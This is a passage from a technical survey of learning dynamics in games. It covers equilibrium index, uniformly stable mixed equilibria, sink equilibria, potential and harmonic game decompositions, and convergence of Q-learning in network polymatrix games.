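Here α is positive and J is a rotation by 90°. The total turn is less than 90°, so the rule still raises payoffs. The rule is stable if its matrix has a positive determinant and a negative trace. The determinant is (α² + β²) det B, which is positive because the index is +1. The trace is α(a + d) + β(b − c). If b ≠ c, a large enough β of the right sign makes it negative. With more actions, the proof splits the space into pieces of one or two dimensions and turns each two-dimensional piece separately.

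The exception b = c occurs, for example, when players earn 2 for matching on any of three actions and 1 otherwise. The even mix then has index +1, but B = [2 1; 1 2]. This is a potential game, so any rule that raises payoffs moves away from the mix. If action 1 earns 1.1 instead of 1 against action 2, the equilibrium becomes learnable, but only under rules that move players more than 88.5° away from the direction in which their payoffs point.

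Learnability is a weak requirement because the rule may be designed for a single game, so Du's theorem does not conflict with Hart and Mas-Colell's. Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues (2026) also note in *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* that index +1 does not guarantee convergence under any particular rule, such as replicator dynamics.

The index also has a meaning that does not involve learning. An equilibrium has index +1 exactly when adding actions that are worse replies to it can make it the game's only equilibrium. In the coordination game, (B, B) becomes the only equilibrium if each player gains an action C that earns 4 against A and ½ against B or C, while A earns 0 and B earns 1 against C. C then always earns more than A, and once nobody plays A, B always earns more than C. No such additions can make the mixed equilibrium the only one.

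Kontogiannis and colleagues proved in September 2026 that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of any index. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games, follows paths that link equilibria. Each path leads from an equilibrium of index −1 to one of index +1, except that one path starts at an artificial point. Finding an equilibrium of any index is as hard as finding either end of some path, and problems of this kind form the class PPAD. Finding one of index +1 requires the end where a path stops, and the corresponding class, PPADS, contains PPAD. Kontogiannis and colleagues showed that finding an index +1 equilibrium is among the hardest problems in PPADS, even when the input is just two payoff tables.

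### Mixed equilibria that do not repel

So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, return to separate players and relax the definition of stability. They ask which mixed equilibria do not repel the players, whichever way each player changes its strategy to raise its payoff. A change of strategy raises a player's payoff, to first order, exactly when it equals some positive-definite matrix times the player's payoff gradient. An equilibrium is uniformly stable if, for every choice of such matrices, the eigenvalues of the resulting dynamics are purely imaginary. The eigenvalues always sum to zero, so if none has a positive real part, all of them must be purely imaginary.

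With two players and two actions each, let s₁ and s₂ be the players' speeds. The eigenvalues are ±√(s₁s₂cd), where c measures how the row player's incentive to use its first action changes with the column player's strategy, and d measures how the column player's incentive changes with the row player's strategy. In the coordination game c = d = 4, so one eigenvalue is positive. In matching pennies c = 4 and d = −4, so the eigenvalues are imaginary at any speeds and the equilibrium is uniformly stable.

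So and Ma link this condition to the players' common interest. Let a and b be the deviations of p and q from the mixed equilibrium. A player's gain is its payoff minus what it would earn by staying at its own equilibrium strategy while the other deviates. In the coordination game, both players gain 4ab, so both benefit if they deviate in the same direction. In matching pennies, one player gains 4ab and the other loses 4ab.

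Their theorem covers games with any number of players. If the eigenvalue condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of a completely mixed equilibrium, no joint move within some neighbourhood gives every player a positive gain of this kind. The condition must hold at all speeds, so it still holds for any group of players when the others slow almost to a halt. Each group's imaginary eigenvalues come in pairs ±iλ with product λ² ≥ 0, so every group's determinant is non-negative. When each player has one free probability, a 1973 theorem of Moré and Rheinboldt then implies that in any joint move at least one player does not gain.

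The title of So and Ma's paper suggests a stronger result than the theorem, which ignores payoffs that a player cannot influence. Suppose that in matching pennies each player also receives 10 whenever the opponent plays Heads. This doesn't change the incentives or the learning, so the equilibrium is still uniformly stable. But each player earns 5 there and would earn at least 9 if both played Heads. Strict equilibria lack even the theorem's weaker guarantee. In the coordination game, (B, B) attracts learners even though both players would gain by moving to A together.

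So and Ma also study convergence when each player moves a fraction η of the way towards a smoothed best reply, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(v(a)/β). The rest points are the quantal response equilibria of the previous section, with β in place of τ. In matching pennies, the rule multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by

(1 − η)² + η²/β²

With β = 0.1, the rule converges if η is below 0.0198. Near the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the same β multiplies small deviations by about 1 + 5.8η, so no η makes the rule converge there. In general, players who start near a mixed equilibrium in a uniformly stable region can get as close to it as they like by lowering β, as long as they lower η roughly in proportion to β². Their error after T rounds is then of order T^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some smoothing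 penalty makes the rule unstable for all small β, whatever η is. So and Ma suspect that almost all penalties have this effect.

### Sink equilibria

If learners do not reach an equilibrium, the game's preference graph may show where they go instead. The graph has one point for each pure profile. When two profiles differ in only one player's action, an arrow points to the one that player prefers. A sink equilibrium is a group of profiles that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves. The coordination game has two, (A, A) and (B, B). In matching pennies, the arrows form a cycle through all four profiles, so the only sink equilibrium contains all four. Shapley's game also has one, made up of the six profiles through which fictitious play cycles.

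Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced sink equilibria in 2005 to measure how much selfish behaviour harms a group. Papadimitriou and Piliouras later proposed using them to predict the long-run behaviour of replicator dynamics. The attractors of these dynamics are the smallest sets that draw in all play starting nearby. Biggar and Shames (2025) recount in *Preference graphs* that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium. This follows almost directly from volume preservation. Flokas and colleagues show that every asymptotically stable set under replicator dynamics contains a pure profile. If a player gains by switching from that profile, play that starts just beside it can move to the resulting profile, so the attractor contains that profile too. Some sequence of such switches leads into a sink equilibrium, which the attractor must therefore contain.

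Biggar and Shames conjectured in 2023 that attractors and sink equilibria match one to one, with each attractor containing exactly one sink equilibrium and each sink equilibrium lying in an attractor. A stronger version held that an attractor consists exactly of the mixed strategies that use only the profiles of its sink equilibrium. Both versions hold in potential games and in two-player zero-sum games, which have only one sink equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou showed that both fail in general in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025, published February 2026).

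Their three-player counterexample contains a small game in which each player picks 0 or 1 and everyone earns 1 if the sum is odd. From (0, 0, 0), any single switch makes the sum odd, after which nobody wants to move. No path of arrows therefore leads from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Under replicator dynamics, however, all three players can move at once. If each plays 1 with the same probability w, then

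dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so play that starts just above w = 0 rises to ½, and play that starts just above ½ rises to 1. An attractor must draw in all nearby play, so an attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must also contain the midpoint, and therefore (1, 1, 1). Extra actions in the full game place (0, 0, 0) in one sink equilibrium and (1, 1, 1) in another, so a single attractor contains both sink equilibria.

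Two-player games need a longer construction, because if such a game has one profile that all arrows leave and another that all arrows enter, a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Biggar and Papadimitriou link several copies of a game in which one player has two actions and the other has three. Replicator paths then lead from one mixed rest point to the next and finally into another sink equilibrium.

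They also show that the stronger conjecture holds for two players under a condition on every two-by-two block of profiles with exactly three in the sink equilibrium. In each such block, the players' gains from moving to the corner opposite the fourth profile must be at least as large as their gains from moving away from that corner. In Shapley's game with the payoffs used earlier, one such corner is (1, 3). The column player gains 1 by moving there from (1, 1), and the row player gains 1 by moving on to (3, 3), so the condition holds. The six-profile cycle is therefore an attractor of replicator dynamics. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) shows that a sink equilibrium that forms a simple cycle is an attractor whatever the sizes of the gains.

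The same paper describes a family of three-player games in which a cycle of six profiles predicts replicator dynamics much better than the Nash equilibrium does. The players' payoffs on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

Attractors can also be too large to make useful predictions. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a game in which one player has two actions and the other has three, one of them strictly dominated. If players start with every action in use, the probability of the dominated action tends to zero. But following the arrows can lead from any of the six profiles to any other, so the only attractor is the whole strategy space. Definitions that drop the requirement of uniform attraction could give sharper predictions. In zero-sum games, where paths circle without approaching any smaller set, chain recurrence describes the long run better than attractors do.

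## 2017 to 2026: potential games, harmonic games and games near them

Strict equilibria attract learners who start nearby, but this doesn't settle where learners go from an arbitrary start. Researchers have proved convergence from every start mainly for two kinds of game, those in which the players' interests align and those in which they conflict. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) showed in *Flows and Decompositions of Games* that every finite game is the sum of a potential game (aligned interests), a harmonic game (conflicting interests) and a remainder that affects nobody's incentives.

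### Splitting a game

In a potential game, whenever one player switches actions, that player's gain equals the change in a single function φ, which is the same for all players. In a harmonic game, the gains from all the single-player switches available at any profile add up to zero. In matching pennies, for example, the row player loses 2 by switching from (Heads, Heads) and the column player gains 2. The remaining component of a game consists of payoffs that a player cannot influence, such as a bonus that depends only on the opponent's action.

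Consider this game:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 1 | 2, 0 |

In a two-by-two game, players who start at (A, A) and switch actions in turn return there after four switches. The four gains in payoff to whichever player switches add up to zero in a potential game and are all equal in a harmonic game. The harmonic part of each gain is therefore the average of the four, and the potential part is the rest.

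| Switch | Gain | Harmonic part | Potential part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column player to B | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| Row player to B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Column player to A | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row player to A | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The harmonic part is matching pennies, and the potential part is the coordination game from the first section. If the harmonic part is multiplied by a λ below ½, both strict equilibria of the coordination game survive. For λ between ½ and 1½, the column player prefers A whatever the row player does, so exponential weights leads to (A, A). For λ above 1½, the column player always prefers to mismatch, the only equilibrium is completely mixed, and exponential weights moves away from it.

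### Climbing the potential, and overshooting

In a potential game, learners who take small steps raise the potential. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues prove this in *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) for gradient play, exponential weights and related rules, even if the players use different penalties. If the step size η is small enough, each round raises the expected potential by at least 1/(2η) times the squared distance that the strategies move. The potential is bounded, so the moves must shrink. With a smooth penalty such as the quadratic one, players who barely move are close to equilibrium, so the strategies form an ε-equilibrium in at least one of the first O(1/ε²) rounds. For the coordination game, the paper uses a step size of 1/12.

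Large steps can overshoot. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study two drivers who choose between two identical roads. A driver alone on a road pays ½, and drivers who share a road pay 1 each. If both start with the same probability p of taking the first road and use exponential weights with η = 10, their log-odds X of that road follow

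X_{t+1} = X_t − 10(p_t − ½)

Near the even mix, each round multiplies the deviation from it by 1 − 10/4 = −1.5, so the drivers overshoot to the other side and end up further away. Play ends up alternating between p ≈ 0.855 and p ≈ 0.145 forever. Any one driver would gain by leaving the crowded road, but the drivers all shift at the same time and crowd the other one. If the roads have different costs, the same kind of equation can have a cycle of length three, which implies cycles of every length and chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke.

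Palaiopanos and colleagues also found a fix, which is to multiply the probability of an action with cost C by 1 − εC instead of the (1 − ε)^C used in exponential weights, where η = −ln(1 − ε). The expected cost potential then falls in every round until play stops changing. This holds in every congestion game, and players can use different values of ε as long as the factors stay positive. If every action starts with positive probability, play converges to Nash equilibria. They prove that the potential falls by writing a constant minus its expected value as a polynomial with non-negative coefficients. The update is then a step that Baum and Eagon had shown to increase any such polynomial.

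In *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games*, Wang, Acharya and colleagues (2025) determine how common the overshooting is across all symmetric games with two players and two actions. Let d₁ be the advantage of action 1 over action 2 when the opponent chooses action 1, and d₂ its advantage when the opponent chooses action 2. The results assume that both players use the same step size and that neither starts with a pure strategy or exactly at the point of indifference.

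| Signs | Example | Start | Limit | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same | prisoner's dilemma | any | the pure equilibrium | any |
| d₁ < 0 < d₂ | two roads | different strategies | a pure equilibrium | any |
| d₁ < 0 < d₂ | two roads | identical strategies | the mixed equilibrium | η < 8/(\|d₁\| + \|d₂\|) |
| d₁ > 0 > d₂ | coordination game | same side of the mixed equilibrium | a pure equilibrium | any |
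| d₁ > 0 > d₂ | coordination game | opposite sides | one of the equilibria | η < 8/(\|d₁\| + \|d₂\|) |

For the two roads, d₁ = −½ and d₂ = ½, so the limit is 8, which is also where the factor 1 − η/4 reaches −1. The drivers' cycle therefore needs both a step size of at least 8 and identical strategies. If their strategies differ slightly at the start, the drivers end up on different roads even with η = 10. Two separate drivers would have identical strategies only by coincidence, but members of a population that shares one strategy always do, which is why chaos persists in the population models of congestion. Wang and colleagues leave open what happens with unequal step sizes or more than two actions.

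### Harmonic games

Recent work uses a wider definition of harmonic games, in which every action has a positive weight and the weighted gains add up to zero at every profile. Let m_i be the sum of player i's weights. Dividing the weights by m_i gives a completely mixed strategy x_i*, and the definition becomes

Σ_i m_i (⟨x_i, v_i⟩ − ⟨x_i*, v_i⟩) = 0 for every strategy profile x

Each bracket is what a player gains by playing its current strategy instead of x_i*, the quantity So and Ma used to measure common interest. Whenever one player gains, another must lose, and the strategies x_i* form an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games with a completely mixed equilibrium are harmonic with equal m_i. But harmonic games can have any number of players and need not be zero-sum, and their equilibria can form a non-convex set. Jordan's three-player game is neither harmonic nor a potential game. When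 all three players match, each gains by switching, so the gains cannot cancel as a harmonic game requires.

As in zero-sum games, each bracket is the rate at which the relative entropy between x_i* and player i's strategy changes under replicator dynamics, so the sum of these entropies, weighted by m_i, stays constant. In *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) extended the recurrence results to this class. They also showed that optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularised-leader converge to Nash equilibrium from any starting point, and that each player's total regret is bounded by a constant.

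They gave no rate. In October 2026 Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, proved an exponential one:

D(x*, x_{t+1}) ≤ 2κ · D(x*, x_0) · exp(−γη²t)

Here D is the distance that the penalty defines (relative entropy for exponential weights), and κ is the ratio of the largest m_i to the smallest. The theorem has four assumptions:

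- The game is harmonic in the weighted sense.
- The penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, and its curvature changes gradually. Entropy and the log-barrier qualify, but the quadratic penalty does not.
- Play starts with every action in use, and the step size is at most 1/(880LBωκ). L and B bound how fast the payoff vectors change and how large they are, and ω bounds how fast the curvature changes.
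- Near every equilibrium that play can reach, the payoff differences that drive learning grow at least in proportion to the distance from it. This always holds in polymatrix games.

There may be more than one equilibrium. Among those that satisfy the identity above, play converges to the one nearest to the starting point, as measured by a weighted version of D.

The proof follows the pattern of the zero-sum case. A proximal step slightly reduces the weighted distance, and the optimistic update stays close enough to the proximal step to keep most of the reduction. The guaranteed speed is modest, since η² is at most about 1/775,000 even if L, B, ω and κ all equal 1. The constant γ depends on the game and the starting point, and no positive value works for all games, because the zero-sum games with slow convergence in earlier sections are also harmonic. Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that without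 optimism, play in harmonic polymatrix games moves away from every completely mixed equilibrium, at a geometric rate while it stays within any fixed distance of that equilibrium.

### Games near the two classes

Guarantees for potential games weaken gradually as a game moves away from the class. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if every gain from switching is within δ of the corresponding gain in some potential game, the potential still rises until play reaches an approximate equilibrium with error of order √δ.

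Convergence in zero-sum games is less robust to small changes in the payoffs. Let each player choose two unrestricted numbers, and let the first player earn x₁y₁ + δx₂y₂ and the second −x₁y₁ + δx₂y₂. With δ = 0.001 the payoffs almost cancel, but the players have a common interest in the second pair of numbers. Optimistic updates, which converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games, make x₁ and y₁ converge to zero here, while x₂ and y₂ grow without limit, doubling about every 7,000 rounds with step size η = 0.1. If the strategies were restricted to a bounded set, the growth would stop at its edge.

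For optimism, it is enough that the players' summed regret is never negative, a weaker condition than the game being zero-sum. The regret bound described earlier subtracts a multiple of the squared changes in strategy, so if the summed regret can't be negative, the total of these squared changes stays below a constant and play slows down. This holds in zero-sum polymatrix games and in two-player games with the same incentives as a zero-sum game. For all of these games, Anagnostides and colleagues show that play reaches an ε-equilibrium in some round within order 1/ε² rounds, again with smooth penalties.

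Some other games, including certain auctions, have a proven minimum for the total payoff that no-regret learners earn on average. If optimistic learners never come close to equilibrium in these games, their average total payoff exceeds that minimum by a fixed amount, because their strategies keep moving, which makes the sum of their regrets more and more negative.

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, tested how well the decomposition predicts learning in arbitrary games. They define

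potentialness = ‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖harmonic part‖)

where the size of a part is the square root of the sum of its squared gains. It is 1 for potential games and 0 for unweighted harmonic ones. In the two-by-two game above it is √20/(√20 + 4) ≈ 0.53. As λ grows, it falls to 0.43 at the point where the last pure equilibrium disappears.

They drew a million random games of each size and ran exponential weights for 2,000 rounds on samples from them. Learning rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and mostly converged above 0.6. This is partly because games with high potentialness are more likely to have a strict equilibrium, the only kind to which this rule can converge. But even among games with a strict equilibrium, learning converged more often when potentialness was higher. Potentialness is very low for all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids, and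 learning failed to converge in them. It is much higher for first-price and second-price auctions, where learning converged.

Potentialness is a flawed predictor for a single game because it depends on the size of the gains as well as their signs. With the payoffs used above for Shapley's game, potentialness is 0.63, yet the game has no pure equilibrium. Both players want to avoid the three outcomes that give them nothing, and this shared interest makes up most of the game but does not single out an outcome where both would stay. The opposite error also occurs. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) studies agents who compete to be served first under a protocol that favours one of each conflicting pair. These games have a harmonic part, but it changes only the size of the gains, not their signs. Every improving move raises a common function, so players converge if they switch one at a time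 and only for a strict gain.

### How small the classes are

Each of these guarantees relies on a single quantity that tracks all the players together. In potential games it is φ. In harmonic games it is the weighted distance from equilibrium, which stays constant without optimism but falls with it. In the wider class of Anagnostides and colleagues, it is the sum of the players' regrets. Few games have such a quantity. If a game is larger than two-by-two and its payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability that it is an exact potential game or a harmonic game is zero, even if the definition of harmonic allows weights.

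Candogan and colleagues calculate the dimension of each part of a game, and the balance between the potential and harmonic parts shifts with the game's size. With two players and ten actions each, the payoffs have 200 dimensions, of which 20 are irrelevant to incentives, 99 belong to the potential part and 81 to the harmonic part. With ten players and two actions each, the payoffs have 10,240 dimensions, which divide into 5,120, 1,023 and 4,097. If payoffs are independent and equally variable, the expected squared size of each part is proportional to its dimension. Potentialness is then about 0.53 in the first game and 0.33 in the second, which explains why Bichler and colleagues found that it falls as games grow.

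Rules that search do much better on random games. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies best-response play with inertia, in which each player switches to a best reply with some probability in each round and otherwise repeats its action. Because one player may switch while all the others repeat their actions, play can follow any path in which players switch to best replies one at a time. In almost all games that have a pure equilibrium and no ties, such paths lead from every profile that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium, so play eventually reaches one and stays there. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially in the number of players if the number of actions per player grows more slowly than about the square root of the number of players.

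Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule with one round of recall finds a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, but the games that make this impossible are rare when there are many players. Games without any best-reply cycle, which include all potential games, are far rarer. Their share is at most exp(−cn2ⁿ) for n players and some constant c > 0. If the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows instead, the share of games in which every pure equilibrium can be reached by best replies tends to a limit below one. Johnston and colleagues do not bound how long the search takes.

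## 2016 to 2026: games played on networks

Few large games are potential or harmonic games, but many have another kind of structure, in which each player deals with only a few others. Suppose three players a, b and c stand in a line. Players a and b play matching pennies, and so do b and c. On each link, the player further left wins if the coins match. With p_a, p_b and p_c for the probabilities of Heads, Heads earns each player more than Tails by

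- 2(2p_b − 1) for player a
- 4(p_c − p_a) for player b
- 2(1 − 2p_b) for player c

In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbors in a network, and its payoff is the sum of the payoffs from those games. If a plays b and b plays c, but a and c don't play each other, a change in a's strategy doesn't affect c's payoffs until b reacts. Learning in such games can depend more on the shape of the network than on the number of players.

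### Zero-sum networks

A polymatrix game is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs add up to zero at every strategy profile, even if the payoffs on individual links do not. In one example, each evader chooses an exit and each inspector watches one exit in its own area. An inspector wins 1 for each evader it catches, and an evader who escapes wins 1. The total always equals the number of evaders, so subtracting a constant makes the game zero-sum. But the total on a single link depends on whether the evader heads for that inspector's area.

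Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, prove that the equilibria of these games are the solutions of a linear programme, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Its variables are a strategy y_i and a number w_i for each player:

minimise Σ_i w_i, where w_i is at least the payoff of every action of player i against y

The smallest feasible w_i is player i's best-reply payoff. Since the players' actual payoffs sum to zero, the sum of their best-reply payoffs is the duality gap, which is zero exactly at equilibrium. The programme is linear because each action's payoff is a sum of terms, each involving one neighbour's strategy. Three-player zero-sum games without this structure are as hard to solve as arbitrary two-player games, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum when a third player is added whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players'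 payoffs.

The two-player result on averages carries over too, as Cai and Daskalakis (2011) had already proved. Other properties of two-player zero-sum games do not carry over to networks:

| Property of two-player zero-sum games | Holds in zero-sum polymatrix games? |
|---|---|
| Equilibria solve a linear programme | yes |
| The set of equilibria is convex | yes |
| No-regret averages converge to equilibrium | yes |
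| A player earns the same in every equilibrium | no |
| Equilibrium strategies maximise a player's worst-case payoff | no |
| Combining strategies from different equilibria gives an equilibrium | no |

The line of three players shows the first two failures if a can only play Heads. Player b then mixes only if c is certain to play Heads, and c prefers Heads when p_b is below ½. The equilibria are p_c = 1 with any p_b from 0 to ½. Player c earns 1 − 2p_b, which ranges from 0 to 1 across these equilibria. An even mix would give c the best worst-case payoff, but c doesn't play it in any of them.

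The last failure comes from joining the ends of the line to form a triangle, in which each player wants to match the next player and mismatch the previous one. The equilibria are the profiles in which all three play Heads with the same probability, including all Heads and all Tails. If a plays Tails while b and c play Heads, the profile is not an equilibrium, because c loses 2 and would win 2 by switching.

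### Exploration in zero-sum networks

The strategies that players use can circle in these networks, as they do in two-player games. Exploration stops this. In Q-learning, a basic method of reinforcement learning, each player keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action earns and moves it towards the latest payoff:

Q_{t+1}(a) = (1 − α)Q_t(a) + α v_t(a)

The player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). The temperature T sets how much it explores. Near T = 0 the player almost always picks the action with the highest estimate, and at a high temperature it picks almost at random. In the idealised version that the following results cover, every player sees its full payoff vector. For small α, the strategies then follow the Q-learning dynamics:

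dx(a)/dt = x(a) · [v(a) − ⟨x, v⟩ − T(ln x(a) − Σ_b x(b) ln x(b))]

This is replicator dynamics with the entropy bonus described earlier (T replaces τ), so its interior rest points are quantal response equilibria.

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove that these dynamics converge in every polymatrix game in which the payoffs, multiplied by fixed positive weights w_i, add up to zero. The players may have different temperatures, as long as all are positive. If x* is the rest point and D is relative entropy, then

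d/dt Σ_i w_i D(x_i*, x_i) = −Σ_i w_i T_i [D(x_i*, x_i) + D(x_i, x_i*)]

As with two players, only the exploration terms remain. If every player uses T = 0.1, the weighted relative entropy at least halves every 6.9 units of time, regardless of the number of players.

Exploration also selects one equilibrium when there are many. In the line where a always plays Heads, the rest point has p_b = 0.39 and p_c = 0.99 at T = 0.1. At T = 0.01, p_b is 0.48, and it approaches ½ as T falls to zero. Leonardos and colleagues suggest selecting an equilibrium by lowering the temperature slowly.

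All players may need to explore for learning to reach the same outcome every time. Leonardos and colleagues simulated a line of seven players between two others whose actions never change. Without exploration, the odd-numbered players settled on the same pure action in all 100 runs, while the even-numbered players ended with a different mix each time. When only players 1 to 3 explored, players 4 and 6 still ended differently from run to run. When all seven explored, every run ended at the same point.

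### How much exploration is enough for any payoffs

Most of these advantages disappear when the links can have arbitrary payoffs. Cai and Daskalakis show that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, as hard as in general games, if some links are zero-sum games and others are coordination games. A later section describes two network games that no single rule of a broad class can solve. A little exploration also no longer guarantees convergence to one point, since learners in the coordination game can still end up near either strict equilibrium.

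Q-learning dynamics always converge with enough exploration, because players at very high temperatures hardly respond to payoffs. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-Learning Dynamics*, prove that the dynamics converge to a unique rest point in any N-player game if every temperature exceeds δ(N − 1), where δ is the most that one opponent can change the payoff of an action by switching actions. This bound grows with N even if most players have no effect on one another.

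A workshop paper of the same year, *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), replaced the number of players with the number of neighbours. For polymatrix games, the condition is

T > ½ σ n

where n is the largest number of neighbours that any player has, and σ measures how far linked players' interests coincide. To find σ, add the two players' payoff tables on a link, cell by cell, and take the largest factor by which the resulting matrix can lengthen a vector. The link with the largest value determines σ. If every link is zero-sum, σ is zero and any positive temperature is enough.

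The proof compares two strategy profiles x and y. Let z_k = x_k − y_k be the difference between player k's strategies in the two profiles. The sum Σ_k ⟨z_k, v_k(x) − v_k(y)⟩ is positive if the payoffs tend to drive the profiles apart. A link between k and l adds at most σ‖z_k‖‖z_l‖ to this sum, which is at most ½σ(‖z_k‖² + ‖z_l‖²). A player with n_k neighbours therefore adds at most ½σn_k‖z_k‖², while its exploration subtracts at least T‖z_k‖². If T exceeds ½σn_k for every player, the total is negative for every pair of different profiles, which is called strict monotonicity. If y is the rest point, this property implies that the relative entropy falls along every path.

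In the coordination game, the two players' payoffs add up to 6 when both choose A and 2 when both choose B, so σ = 6. The table shows the condition applied to 15 players who each play this game with all their neighbours.

| Network | Largest number of neighbours | Condition | Coordination game, 15 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | T > σ | T > 6 |
| Complete graph | N − 1 | T > ½σ(N − 1) | T > 42 |

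A ring can therefore have any number of players at the same temperature. For networks where every link carries the same game, *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) replaces n with the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. The condition stays the same for a ring or a complete graph, but in a star, where one player is linked to all the others, the eigenvalue is √(N − 1), and the threshold for 15 players falls from 42 to 11.2.

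Their simulations show the same pattern. In a version of Shapley's game, the lowest temperature at which learning settled stayed the same as players were added to a ring, but grew linearly with the number of players in a complete graph. The star network fell in between. These thresholds were all lower in a game close to rock-paper-scissors, where σ is 0.04, compared with 2 in the Shapley game.

### Continuous actions

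The same kind of argument works without exploration if players have continuous actions and their own costs keep them in check. An equilibrium x* is a point where Σ_k ⟨x_k − x_k*, v_k(x*)⟩ ≤ 0 for every x, with v_k now the gradient of player k's payoff. Mathematicians know this problem as a variational inequality. Francesca Parise and Asuman Ozdaglar in 2019, and Emerson Melo in 2018, used it to find network conditions under which the equilibrium is unique. For a simple example, let each player choose a number x_k and earn x_k + g x_k Σ_l x_l − ½x_k², where the sum runs over its neighbours. Under gradient play,

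dx_k/dt = 1 + g Σ_l x_l − x_k

If g is positive, players encourage one another, and play converges when g times the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is below 1. This means g < ½ on a ring and g < 1/14 in a complete graph of 15 players. If g is negative, players are rivals, and the smallest eigenvalue matters instead. It is −1 in a complete graph of any size, so play converges whenever g > −1. Play is less stable on a large ring, which is less dense, and converges only if g is above about −½. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025) point out in *Convergence and Connectivity* that many algorithms based on this approach require players to know their payoff functions or gradients.

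### Random networks

Leonte and colleagues study networks in which each pair of N players is linked with probability p, independently of the other pairs. Their condition for convergence is T > σρ, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix and every link carries the same game. It lacks the factor ½ and is therefore twice as strict as the 2024 version. With probability at least 1 − ε,

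ρ ≤ (N − 1)p + √(2(N − 1)p(1 − p) ln(2N/ε)) + ⅔ ln(2N/ε)

The first term is the expected number of neighbours. For 200 players and ε = 0.05, the bound is 29 if p = 0.05 and 181 if p = 0.75. If the expected number of neighbours stays fixed as the network grows, the bound increases only logarithmically with N.

Leonte and colleagues ran Q-learning for 4,000 rounds and counted a run as converged if strategies had almost stopped changing in the last 300. In one of their games, a version of rock-paper-scissors, a draw gives one player 0.5 and the other −0.3, so σ = 0.2. With p = 0.05, all 50 runs converged at temperatures below 2, even with more than 150 players, whereas the theorem requires a temperature above about 4.9 for 150 players. With p = 0.75, learning could fail with as few as 25 players. The pattern was the same in games whose payoffs differed from link to link, which the theorem does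 not cover. They also cite simulations from 2018 in which everyone interacted with everyone else, and learning with little exploration failed with as few as five players.

In 1,024 runs with 200 players in five communities, the communities with fewer internal links settled at lower temperatures. Players with fewer neighbours may therefore need less exploration. The proof above supports this, since it requires each player's temperature to exceed only ½σ times that player's number of neighbours.

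### What exploration costs

A high temperature makes play predictable but can leave it far from a Nash equilibrium. At a rest point of the Q-learning dynamics, the bracket in the formula is zero for every action. What a player could gain by deviating is therefore exactly

T · (max_a ln x(a) − Σ_b x(b) ln x(b))

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues measure distance from Nash equilibrium by the largest value over all players. This is at most 0.28T when each player has two actions, 0.46T with three and 1.1T with ten.

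In the ring of coordination games at T = 6, everyone plays A with probability 0.62. Each player earns 2.6 and could earn 1.1 more by always playing A. If everyone always played A, each would earn 6. But the condition requires far more exploration than is necessary in this game. Learning converges to the same point from every start once T exceeds about 0.56, and at T = 0.6 everyone plays A more than 99.99% of the time.

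Players can do poorly even when none of them would gain much by deviating. If matching on either action gives a payoff of 1, the condition for a ring is T > 2, and the only rest point under that condition is the even mix. This is an exact Nash equilibrium, but each player matches its neighbours only half the time.

Convergence can lower payoffs. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras prove that if the average play of no-regret learners in a polymatrix game converges to an equilibrium, their total payoff over time is at least as high as at that equilibrium, even if their play never settles. In their simulations of 35 random games with five or seven players, the players' average total payoff tended to fall as the temperature rose, though not in every game.

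Hussain, Leonte and colleagues start at a temperature that guarantees convergence, then repeatedly lower it for the player with the most to gain from deviating. They stop when play no longer settles. In 500 random games on rings of 15 players, this generally brought play closer to a Nash equilibrium. The method needs a coordinator who sees everyone's strategies, and no one has proved how far the temperatures can fall before learning becomes unstable.

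## 2019 to 2026: impossibility by topology, and the question of computation

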